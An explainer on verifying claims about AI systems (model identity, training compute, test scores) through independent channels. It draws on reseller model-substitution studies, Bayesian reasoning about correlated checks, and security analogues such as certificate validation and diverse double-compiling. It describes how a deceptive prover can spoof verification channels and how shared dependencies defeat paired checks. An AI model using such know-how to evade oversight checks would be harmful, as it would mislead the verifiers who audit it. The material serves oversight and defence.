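# Checking Claims About AI Systems Through Independent Channels

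## Claims about AI systems and the channels that check them

AI verification is the practice of checking whether claims about an AI system are true without relying on the word of whoever makes them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes it as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. It is useful to customers who pay for a particular model, regulators who set rules for large training runs, and states that have agreed to limits and want to know whether the other parties are complying.

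A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet might claim that a particular answer came from model M, that training M took C operations, and that M scored S on a test. These claims concern quite different things, but the company holds nearly all the evidence for each of them.

In this field, the *prover* is the party that makes a claim and wants others to believe it. Here the prover is the company, but it can also be a cloud operator or a state. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim. A *channel* is one route by which evidence reaches the verifier, with its own source, instrument and assumptions. The wording of a model's answers is one channel, and the reading on a data centre's electricity meter is another. *Spoofing* a channel means making it indicate that a false claim is true. A check can go wrong by letting a false claim pass, which is a *false acceptance*,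 or by rejecting or flagging a true one, which is a *false alarm*.

### Which model answered

A language model is a short program together with its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how the program responds to text. *Training* adjusts the weights on data until the responses are good. *Inference* uses the trained weights to produce an answer, and happens on the provider's machines. The customer sends text and receives text, along with a few items of data such as the model's name and the length of the answer. The provider's software fills in the name and could easily fill in a different one. A regulator or rival state that opens an account sees the same information as any other customer.

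Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, warned that a cloud service might save computation by running a less powerful model than advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries that the developers do not serve. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 offers in all. They mainly used fingerprinting, comparing each offer's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 offers did not match the advertised model. At two of the resellers, the product sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model.

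The finding covers three resellers and no official service. A fingerprint match is statistical evidence about which model runs behind an interface, but it does not prove the model's identity or anyone's intent. The finding still matters beyond the resellers' own customers because Zhang and colleagues traced 17 such services to 187 research papers. Some scores in the literature may therefore be attributed to the wrong model.

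Customers often would not notice a bad substitute. The supposed GPT-5 at those two resellers scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third reseller sold a model as GPT-4o-mini, but its fingerprint pointed to a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B. Those two models score almost the same on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions (42.93% for Qwen and 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini), but differ widely on AIME 2025 (3.33% and 14.44%), so whether a customer could notice the swap depends on what they ask. The resellers' prices also did not predict how far accuracy fell.

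In the reverse case, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a medical examination fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the genuine model with a reduced allowance for step-by-step reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists settings that change how a system behaves while its weights stay the same, including standing instructions, filters, tool access and the rules that route a request to one model or another. For a verifier to test the claim "this answer came from M", the claim has to name both the weights and the settings.

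To measure the fingerprinting method's error rate, the researchers built six services whose contents they knew, three honest and three with a substitute model. The method wrongly reported a substitute in 3% of its decisions on the honest services and missed the substitute in 5% of its decisions on the others. These rates apply to the substitutes they chose, and a closer imitation of the claimed model would pass more often.

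### How much computation training took

A *floating-point operation* is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training consists of an enormous quantity of these steps, and the claim "C operations" is a count of them. Anyone with the right inputs can estimate the count:

C = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds

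To take an invented but plausible example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outsiders lack most of these inputs. The customer has none of them, since a model's answers don't show how long its training took. The regulator has whatever figure the company reported in a filing. A rival state may be able to photograph the building and estimate how many chips the company bought. That gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done in a year, but it doesn't show how hard the chips worked, for how long, or on what. The company may also have reasons to overstate the figure to impress investors, or to understate it so that a model might stay under a legal threshold.

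Even an honest figure is hard to check, because two careful people could report different values of C for the same project. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the field had no standard method for measuring and reporting computation. Developers mix number formats within a single run, and a simple count gives 8-bit and 64-bit operations equal weight, though they make different demands on the hardware. Developers also combine different kinds of chip and build on earlier models, and the computation used to train those models may or may not belong in the total.

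Repeating the training would answer many of these questions, but it costs about as much as the original run. Partly for this reason, the 2020 report recommended that governments fund more computing power at universities, so that academics could replicate companies' projects and confirm or undermine what the companies said about them. The report also suggested a cheaper check, which is to compare the computing power a company owns with the amount its declared project used. If the company owns more, an auditor has grounds to ask what the rest was used for.

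Little had changed for ordinary audits by 2026. Brundage and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels, from a few weeks of testing through an interface to continuous verification that assumes the company may be trying to deceive. They write that at the two lower levels, auditors will probably have to take claims about computation on trust and cannot detect a training run that the company has not disclosed.

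### What the model scored

A test score seems the easiest of the three to confirm when the questions are public, because a customer can put them to the model and mark the answers. The customer's result may differ from S even if the company reported S honestly, since scores depend on the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the time allowed for reasoning. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. If the questions are secret or the model is unreleased, customers and rival states cannot check the score, and a regulator can check it only by using its legal powers.

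Auditors with inside access can do better. At the second of the four levels, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to check whether the company carried them out as described. This catches carelessness and cherry-picking, but it assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors.

A claim about a model's score also cannot be more certain than the claim that the named model took the test. Zhang and colleagues ran a safety test that rates how harmful a model's answers are when someone tries to trick it into misbehaving. Under one form of attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through resellers. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller and reported the lower score would have understated the risk of the model named in the paper, even with every answer marked correctly.

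### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Many channels rely on three tools from cryptography, and each of them does a narrower job than people tend to suppose.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A one-line hash can therefore identify a file of weights that fills many disks.

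A *commitment* uses such a label to fix data in advance. The company publishes the hash of M's weights on the day of the test. A year later, a verifier with access to the weights hashes them again, and if the hashes match, these are the weights the company committed to. If the data is easy to guess, such as a score between 0 and 100, an outsider could hash every possibility and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company appends a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals both later. A commitment prevents undetected changes, but it cannot show that the data was right to begin with, because a company can also commit to the wrong weights or a false log.

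A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature from the message and the key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the company signs the sentence "model M produced this answer", the customer can later prove that the company made the statement and that nobody altered it, but the statement may still be false. Attestation, in which the signing key sits inside a chip that reports on the software it is running, makes the statement somewhat more trustworthy because the company would have to defeat the chip to lie.

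### Origins of the concern

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in April 2019. AI companies had been publishing ethical principles, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. It recommended ten mechanisms, including third-party audits, secure hardware for machine learning and precise measurement of computation. OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, said it would look to adopt several of them. An appendix on arms control noted that hardware is easier to govern than code or data, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and each chip performs a finite number of operations per second.

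Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned that observation into a design for checking compliance with domestic or international rules on large training runs. The field's use of the terms prover and verifier comes largely from this paper. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, with a hash to show whether the snapshot had been altered. The prover would keep enough records of each run to show an inspector how the training had produced those weights. Authorities would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. The design concerns the claim about C, and it uses several kinds of evidence because a chip's owner could tamper with the records the chip makes about itself.

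### Repeating a claim and checking it

Two pieces of evidence can support a claim no more strongly than one, depending on where they come from. People regularly confuse three situations.

Sometimes a second piece of evidence only repeats the claim. Zhang and colleagues found that several sellers of model access had put badges reading "model verification passed" on their pricing pages. Such a badge doesn't independently confirm the model's name, because both come from the seller, and one willing to misstate the name could also make up the badge.

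A second method can sometimes provide a real check. After fingerprinting, the same researchers applied Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether a reseller's answers and the official service's answers could have come from the same model. A reseller cannot directly set the result of either method, and the two often agreed. For instance, both gave evidence that what one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini was a different model. But both methods rely on the text of the answers, so a model that imitated the official model's answers closely enough could pass both, as the researchers acknowledge. They describe the second test as independent evidence. It is independent in the everyday sense that it uses a different calculation, but not in the stricter sense that matters against a deceiver, where the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely.

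In the third situation, a claim is checked through a channel that fails for different reasons. In Shavit's design, for example, a signed record from a chip misleads the verifier if the owner has extracted the key or altered the chip, so Shavit adds inspectors who physically examine chips for tampering. The inspectors can also be wrong if they overlook a subtle modification or examine too few chips. But forging a record does not hide the marks of tampering from an inspector with a microscope, so a cheat has to defeat both checks. The two checks are not fully independent. If the inspectors choose their sample from a list that the prover supplies, chips in a warehouse missing from the list escape both checks, which is why the design needs the supply-chain monitoring.

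The list in that example is a *shared dependency*, meaning a key, component, dataset, person or assumption that two or more channels rely on. Only the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four audit levels calls for verification by multiple teams "with no shared dependencies". In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

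## How evidence from several channels combines

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability about how a new observation should change a belief, and it shows how much a second channel is worth. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. A channel *passes* a claim when its result agrees with the claim, and after a pass the rule gives:

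odds after = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. A channel that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

If a channel passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, its likelihood ratio for a pass is 9.5. For a verifier who starts with even odds, one pass raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90.5%. A failed check shifts the odds further, lowering the probability from 50% to about 5%, because the channel fails 90% of false claims and only 5% of true ones.

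The starting odds matter a lot. A verifier who starts out thinking only one claim in ten is true would be 51% confident in a claim after one pass.

### Multiplying the ratios

Suppose a second channel with the same error rates also passes the claim. If its errors are independent of the first channel's, the verifier can multiply the odds by 9.5 again, giving 90.25 to 1, or a probability of about 98.9%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, notes that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are mathematically equivalent to a single piece with a ratio of ten billion. Several mediocre channels can therefore provide as much evidence as one excellent channel, which may be impossible to build.

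The multiplication is valid only if the channels are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the result of one channel gives no information about the result of the other. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity, each with its own small errors. Their readings are nearly always close, so they are strongly dependent in the ordinary sense. But for any given true value, the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other. Two good channels will likewise agree most of the time, because both respond to the truth. The verifier should worry about channels that tend to be wrong on the same claims.

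Conditional independence has to hold separately for true claims and for false ones, and it can hold for one group without the other. It is harder to achieve for false claims because a claim can be false in several ways, some harder to detect than others. For example, the claim "this answer came from M" is true in only one way, but it is false if the answer came from a much smaller model, a compressed copy of M, or a close imitation.

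### Correlated failures

When two channels each pass a fraction q of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those mistakes, the probability that both pass a false claim is:

P(both pass if false) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

With q at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the probability that both channels pass a false claim is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. If the channels are still independent on true claims, both pass a true claim with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then about 16.4 instead of 90.25, and belief in the claim reaches only 94.3%.

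| Correlation between failures on false claims | Both channels pass a false claim | Belief after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 90.0% |

When both channels pass exactly the same false claims, a second pass adds no support for a claim. Belief in the last row is slightly lower than the 90.5% after a single pass, because the second channel is certain to pass any false claim the first has passed but would still reject 5% of true claims. The second pass is therefore very weak evidence that the claim is false. If the channels also reject the same true claims, belief stays at 90.5%.

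Channels can be correlated without sharing any component. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show this for intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for attacks. They suppose that for any particular attack x, detector A misses it with probability θ_A(x) and detector B with probability θ_B(x), and that the two fail independently on that attack. The probability that both miss the next attack is nevertheless:

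P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

The correlation of 0.5 in the example could easily arise in this way. Suppose that two in every eleven false claims come with a careful fake, which each channel independently passes 55% of the time, and that neither channel ever passes the other nine. Each channel then passes 10% of false claims overall, as before, and both pass a false claim with probability 2/11 × 0.55², or 5.5%. The channels' errors are correlated, even though the channels have no contact and no common parts, because some false claims are harder for both to catch.

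Software engineers hoped that if two programs written by separate teams each failed once in a thousand uses, they would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini recount that in experiments the failures were quite strongly correlated, and in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product of the two failure rates. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs, but less reliable than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

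A correlation measured on past cases also doesn't show what caused it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, had the same training, or talked to each other. Each of these would produce agreement, but their effects would differ in a new situation. Fresh test results would remove the first source of dependence but not the second. The same problem arises when AI agents are used as checkers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

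If all the channels can fail together, even very rarely, that limits how confident any amount of agreement can make us. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police line-ups. In the model, 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Beyond a certain point, more agreement lowers it, because witnesses at a fair line-up sometimes make mistakes, so a long unbroken run of identifications suggests the line-up was badly run. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient rule of Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had voted to condemn.

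The invented channels behave similarly. If in 1% of cases a hidden fault makes every channel pass, belief in the claim is 97.8% after two passes, peaks at 98.8% after four, and falls to 98.4% after ten. Two passes from channels without the common fault would give 98.9%. A verifier with ten channels would gain more from finding and removing the fault than from adding an eleventh.

### Rules for accepting a claim

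A verifier often has to accept or reject a claim, and so needs a rule for when channels disagree. The simplest rules are to accept the claim if all channels pass, if at least one passes, or if at least k out of n pass. The table gives the error rates of these rules for the invented channels, assuming conditional independence.

| Rule | True claims rejected (false alarms) | False claims accepted (false acceptances) |
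|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two must pass | 9.75% | 1% |
| Either of two may pass | 0.25% | 19% |
| At least two of three must pass | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass | 14.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring both channels to pass cuts false acceptances by a factor of ten but nearly doubles false alarms, because a true claim is rejected if it fails either channel. Accepting a pass from either channel has the opposite effect. It also accepts claims on which the channels disagree, which have only about a 35% chance of being true given even starting odds. The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single channel, but it requires building and running two more channels.

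False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, a verifier who requires both channels to pass would flag about 10 false claims and 97 true ones, so nine in ten flags would fall on honest provers. The rule is workable if a flag leads to a closer look, but would be very unfair if it led straight to a penalty.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same trade-off for intrusion detectors. When an alarm from any detector counts, which is equivalent to requiring every channel to pass, adding a detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but it also brings more false alarms and higher running costs. They also note that when some voters may have been compromised, a designer can require a larger majority. This makes it harder for an attacker to control the outcome, but the vote will more often fail to reach a decision.

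### Redundant and complementary channels

All the examples so far use *redundant* channels, which test the same claim more than once. Channels can also be *complementary*, meaning that each narrows down an unknown the other cannot measure, and the verifier learns something about the claim only by combining them.

Suppose a company claims that a training run used one million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. An inspector counts 10,000 chips but cannot tell how long they ran. Dated records show that the run lasted 100 days, but not how many chips it used. Either finding alone is compatible with almost any total, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and so is the product of the two ratios. But together the findings give exactly the claimed total. Multiplying the ratios misses this because the findings are not conditionally independent. If the claim is true, the number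 of chips determines the number of days. In this case the dependence makes the evidence stronger, and the verifier has to calculate the joint probability of the two findings.

Complementary channels extend what a verifier can find out, but they offer little protection against spoofing. If the company hides half its chips, the inspector counts 5,000 and the calculated total is half the real one. Even accurate records of the dates won't reveal this. To catch it, the verifier needs some redundancy, such as a third channel that estimates total chip-days directly. A false value in any one of the three measurements would then produce a contradiction, though the verifier wouldn't know from this which one was false. A prover could still avoid detection by falsifying two of them consistently.

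Researchers who study argument draw a similar distinction between convergent arguments, which separately support a conclusion, and linked arguments, which support it only together. One proposed rule rates a convergent case as highly as its strongest argument and a linked case only as highly as its weakest. Pilditch and colleagues reject both halves. The first would give a single witness the same weight as that witness plus thousands of others who were only slightly less reliable. The second is wrong because a chain of inferences can support its conclusion more strongly than its weakest step would suggest.

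### What an attacker changes

The 10% figure for false claims normally comes from a trial in which testers present the channel with a collection of fakes, so it is an average over that collection. A prover who wants to deceive the verifier looks for a fake that works rather than picking one at random from the collection. The 5% miss rate of Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting method has the same limitation.

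In the example with careful and crude fakes, the two channels together pass 5.5% of false claims on average. A prover who knows which fakes are careful will submit only those, and both channels will pass the same fake 30% of the time. Two passes would then justify only about 75% confidence in a claim, even though the channels haven't changed. If the prover can also retry after each failure without penalty, the chance of eventual success rises with each attempt.

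Decision rules also work differently against an attacker. If a claim is accepted when any one channel passes it, the prover needs to spoof only the weakest channel. If every channel must pass it, the prover has to spoof them all or find a shared dependency that defeats several at once. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this in connection with the 13 root servers of the internet's address system, each of which was meant to be able to keep the service running alone. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces about 13 times the work of attacking one. If all the servers have the same software flaw, attacking the other 12 takes hardly any extra effort.

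Littlewood and Strigini argue, against some security specialists, that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come or when, even if the attacker knows exactly what they are doing. They concede that statistics can support a forecast about vandalism by large numbers of people much better than one about a single attack by a hostile government. Their position seems right, but it means that a verifier facing a capable state has to estimate the probability of spoofing by judging that state's abilities and motives, and can use tests on ordinary fakes only to inform that judgement.

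Designers can make channels less sensitive to the attacker's choice. Littlewood and Strigini use the term *tailored diversity* for a design in which each layer of defence is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. Suppose there are two equally common types of fake, and that channel A passes 18% of the first type and 2% of the second, while channel B does the reverse. Each channel then passes 10% of fakes overall. If the channels fail independently within each type, both pass a fake of either type only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% for fully independent channels that each pass 10%. The attacker gains nothing by switching from one type to the other. Even if failures within a type are correlated, the joint rate cannot exceed the better channel's rate of 2%.

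These figures cover only two known types, and a prover may invent a third that both channels miss. But they show why Littlewood and Strigini want developers to test detectors separately on each category of attack. An average alone could not distinguish this pair of channels from the pair in which both accepted the same careful fakes.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science have long debated the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, the more general assumption that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. Some earlier writers claimed to have proved it.

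In 2002, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, described a model in which it is sometimes false, and they developed the subject further in a book the following year. Their instrument, which could equally well be a witness, is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always reports correctly. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. They then ask whether two positive reports are more convincing from a single instrument or from two independent ones. When the reports concern the same testable fact, two instruments are better only if:

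(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

The thesis therefore fails when an instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable one seldom gives positive reports. If r and a are both 0.2, for example, the left side is 0.64. Suppose the starting odds are even and the fact reported is the hypothesis itself. Two positive reports from one instrument then raise belief in the hypothesis to about 88%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to about 84%. A randomiser that is positive only a fifth of the time is unlikely to give two positives in a row, so a second positive from the same instrument is good evidence that the instrument works. With two instruments, each has given only one positive report, which could have been a fluke.

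Under Bovens and Hartmann's condition, the thesis can fail only if r and a are both below one half. The invented channel used above is far from that region. In their model, it corresponds to an instrument that is reliable 85% of the time (r = 0.85) and otherwise passes two-thirds of claims at random (a = 2/3). Two passes from the same instrument would give a 93.2% probability that the claim is true, compared with 98.9% for passes from two independent instruments.

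Claveau later argued, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), that an unreliable source is better thought of as systematically biased than as a randomiser. A thermometer that always reads high will give the same wrong answer tomorrow, so a second reading from it adds nothing. If unreliable sources are biased in this way, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more than one repeated source. However, when sources were only partly independent, Claveau found cases in which a little more independence reduced the support for the hypothesis, though only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

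Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis can fail even with more reliable sources when what the sources report on also varies. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence of the hypothesis has a one-third chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A first positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the same source then reports a different consequence, belief falls to 67%. Each consequence is uncommon even when the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports make it more likely that the source is biased towards positive answers. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

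Part of this case against the thesis has since weakened. Landes (2021) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that his counterexamples disappear with a better one. Claveau and Grenier use the same measure for partly independent sources, so their results on that point are also in doubt. The example with the two consequences doesn't depend on this measure, so it is unaffected.

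The exceptions differ in other models. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider sources that are biased but still respond somewhat to the truth, such as medical studies funded by a drug's manufacturer. In their model, repeating the same kind of study is better than varying it if a positive result from a biased study has a higher likelihood ratio than one from an unbiased study. The probability that the study is biased doesn't affect which strategy is better. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, use ranges of probability instead of exact values. The thesis then splits into two, one about increasing support for a hypothesis and the other about reducing uncertainty, and both can fail.

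None of these models includes a prover who is trying to control what a source reports. A spoofed channel resembles Claveau's biased source because it will pass the false claim every time the verifier repeats the check. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, its value of a is close to 1, so their condition for preferring two independent instruments holds however low r is. A verifier who suspects spoofing therefore has good reason to use a second, independent channel rather than repeat the first check, provided the same spoofing doesn't defeat both channels.

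## Paired checks in computer security and arms control

Banks, browser makers and nuclear inspectors used paired checks against deceivers long before anyone needed to verify claims about AI. Attackers have tested some of these pairs for decades, and their successes show where two seemingly independent channels rely on the same thing.

### Two-factor login

Someone who logs in to a bank claims to be the account holder. A password is weak evidence for this, since anyone who guesses or steals it can type it in. *Multi-factor authentication* requires at least two kinds of evidence: something the person knows (a password), something they have (a phone or a small hardware key), or something they are (a fingerprint). If the bank requires both a password and a phone, a thief who gets one still needs the other.

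*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the current federal rules and defines three levels of assurance. At the middle level, according to NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a person must prove control of two distinct factors, so two passwords are not enough. A fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device.

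A deliberate attack can greatly raise a biometric sensor's error rate. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows a sensor to accept at most one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the account holder. For deliberate fakes, it recommends an acceptance rate below 7%. A sensor that only just met both limits would accept fakes about 700 times as often as casual impostors.

Two factors can also fail together. Suppose a customer types a password into a banking app and the bank sends a code to the same phone. The code travels by a separate route, but malicious software on the phone could read both. NIST allows the second route to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one route to the other without the user's participation. Neither the password nor the code shows whether the phone meets that condition. Because both factors depend on the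 phone, they are not independent channels.

The phone number is another weak point, because a criminal who gets it moved to a new SIM card will receive the codes. NIST advises services to check for a recent SIM change before sending a code. The phone network is the only route NIST currently classes as restricted, so a service that uses it must assess the risk, warn users and offer an alternative. If the service also resets forgotten passwords by text message, anyone who controls the number can get past both factors.

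Using two separate devices doesn't protect a user who enters both results on a fake website, because the site can pass them to the real one. NIST points out that typing a code by hand does not tie it to a particular session, so a third typed code would have the same flaw. A cryptographic key solves this if its response depends on the website's name or on the connection, because a response given to the fake site is then useless at the real one. NIST requires this protection at its highest assurance level and requires services at the middle level to at least offer it.

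### Web certificates

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain, such as example.com. Browsers use it to check that they have reached the right site. Before issuing one, a *certificate authority* must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It might ask the applicant to put a random value on the website, then fetch the page to check for it.

The authority's request travels across many networks, which tell each other which addresses they can reach and often take each other's word for it. A network that makes a false announcement can attract traffic meant for someone else. If it diverts the authority's request, the authority will find the random value on the attacker's server and issue the certificate to the wrong party. In 2022, attackers used this kind of fraud to steal cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars, as Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee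 and colleagues (2023) recount in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*

Many diversions affect only part of the internet, so an authority that checks from a second location may still reach the genuine site. According to *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020), one extra location raises the chance of catching a localised diversion from 61% to 84%. That is close to the roughly 85% expected if two locations each caught 61% independently.

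The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, made such checks compulsory through *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). No member voted against it. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* phase the rule in over 21 months. The table's location counts exclude the authority's primary location.

| In force from | Minimum remote locations | Remote locations that may disagree |
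|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | No binding limit |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 1 |

For the first six months, a certificate authority had to run the checks but could issue the certificate regardless of the results. Since March 2026, the remote locations that agree must also be in at least two of the five internet registry regions.

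Several of the forum's conditions are meant to reduce shared dependencies. Locations must be at least 500 km apart. They may not share a stored copy of results from the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. If they did, one corrupted copy would mislead them all.

Under the voting rule, an authority that uses six or more remote locations may ignore two disagreements. With six, an attacker must mislead the primary location and four of the remote ones, which is no harder than misleading four of five and may be easier. In exchange, the authority turns away fewer honest applicants.

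Cimaszewski and colleagues estimated how well the method protects customers of Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority. They defined a domain's *resilience* as the share of networks that could not use a certain kind of diversion to obtain a false certificate for it. Median resilience was 76% with one location and 88% with the several locations that Let's Encrypt then used. Adding two locations run by different cloud companies would have raised it to over 97%, requiring every existing location to agree would have raised it to 96.5%, and making both changes would have raised it to over 99%.

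These figures come from simulations based on real routing data and about a million domains. They largely leave out diversions that spread across the whole internet and mislead every location at once. The researchers argue that network monitoring can detect those attacks, which makes it a useful second defence with a different weakness.

Every location also has to look up the domain through the same set of name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries for it. In simulations that left out existing protections for internet routes, adding attacks on these lookups cut resilience from 95% to 75% with several locations, and from 83% to 42% with one.

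Dai, Shulman and Waidner (2021) had already exploited this dependency in *Let's Downgrade Let's Encrypt*. For 24.53% of about a million domains, they could make all of the authority's locations rely on a single name server of the attacker's choosing. This left more than 107,000 domains open to fraudulent certificates. The researchers blamed Let's Encrypt's design, which picked locations from a small fixed set and let outsiders influence which name server each location used.

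### A second compiler

A *compiler* translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Its distributor claims that the compiler's own machine code faithfully translates its published source. Reading the source cannot confirm this, because a compromised compiler can insert malicious instructions that appear nowhere in the source, including when it compiles a new version of itself.

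Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated the problem and described it in a 1984 lecture. As Schneier (2006) recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson's altered compiler let him log in to a victim's system without a password. The victim examined the machine code and found nothing, because the compiler had also corrupted the tool used to read it. The inspection depended on the compiler it was supposed to check, so it was not the separate channel it appeared to be.

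Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed bringing in a second compiler. Suppose we suspect compiler A, whose source code is available and which is supposed to have compiled itself. The check has three steps:

1. Compile A's source with a different compiler, T. The resulting program should behave like A, but its machine code will probably differ, because T translates in its own way.
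2. Use that program to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect copy of A, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 should translate code exactly as A's source prescribes. The program from step 2 will therefore be identical to A if A has not been adding hidden instructions to itself. If it has, the two will differ, unless T adds the same instructions. T can be slow and have other faults, since it only has to compile A's source correctly and be free of the same attack.

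*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC. A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, since it can also come from a compiler defect or from something harmless, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output. A match is strong evidence that the machine code corresponds to the source, but if the source itself contains a malicious instruction, both routes will reproduce it.

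*Reproducible builds* apply the same principle to other software. Several people compile the same source on their own machines and compare hashes of the results. If an attacker alters the build on only one machine, its hash won't match the others. But the comparison can't detect malicious code that was already in the shared source. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in the released source package of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. People who built from that package could have produced identical copies of a compromised program.

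The builders may also share hardware or an operating system, and separately written compilers can contain the same mistake, as independently written programs have in experiments. Evron (2009) remarked that trust can be questioned at each level down the chain until someone takes something on faith. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can reasonably cover other components too. A checker can then replace more of the system for the second build, though this takes more work and still leaves something to trust.

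### Timing a reply

A secret key can identify a device but cannot show where it is. Thieves use this to steal cars with keyless entry. They relay radio signals between the car and a key fob inside the owner's house, and the car unlocks because the fob's response is genuine.

*Distance bounding* adds a clock. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, and the device answers using its key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

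maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so a reply within one millisecond must come from at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a limit of 100 km. A verifier can use the lower figure only if the signal could not have taken a faster route, such as a radio link, for any part of the way. Otherwise, the safe limit is still 150 km.

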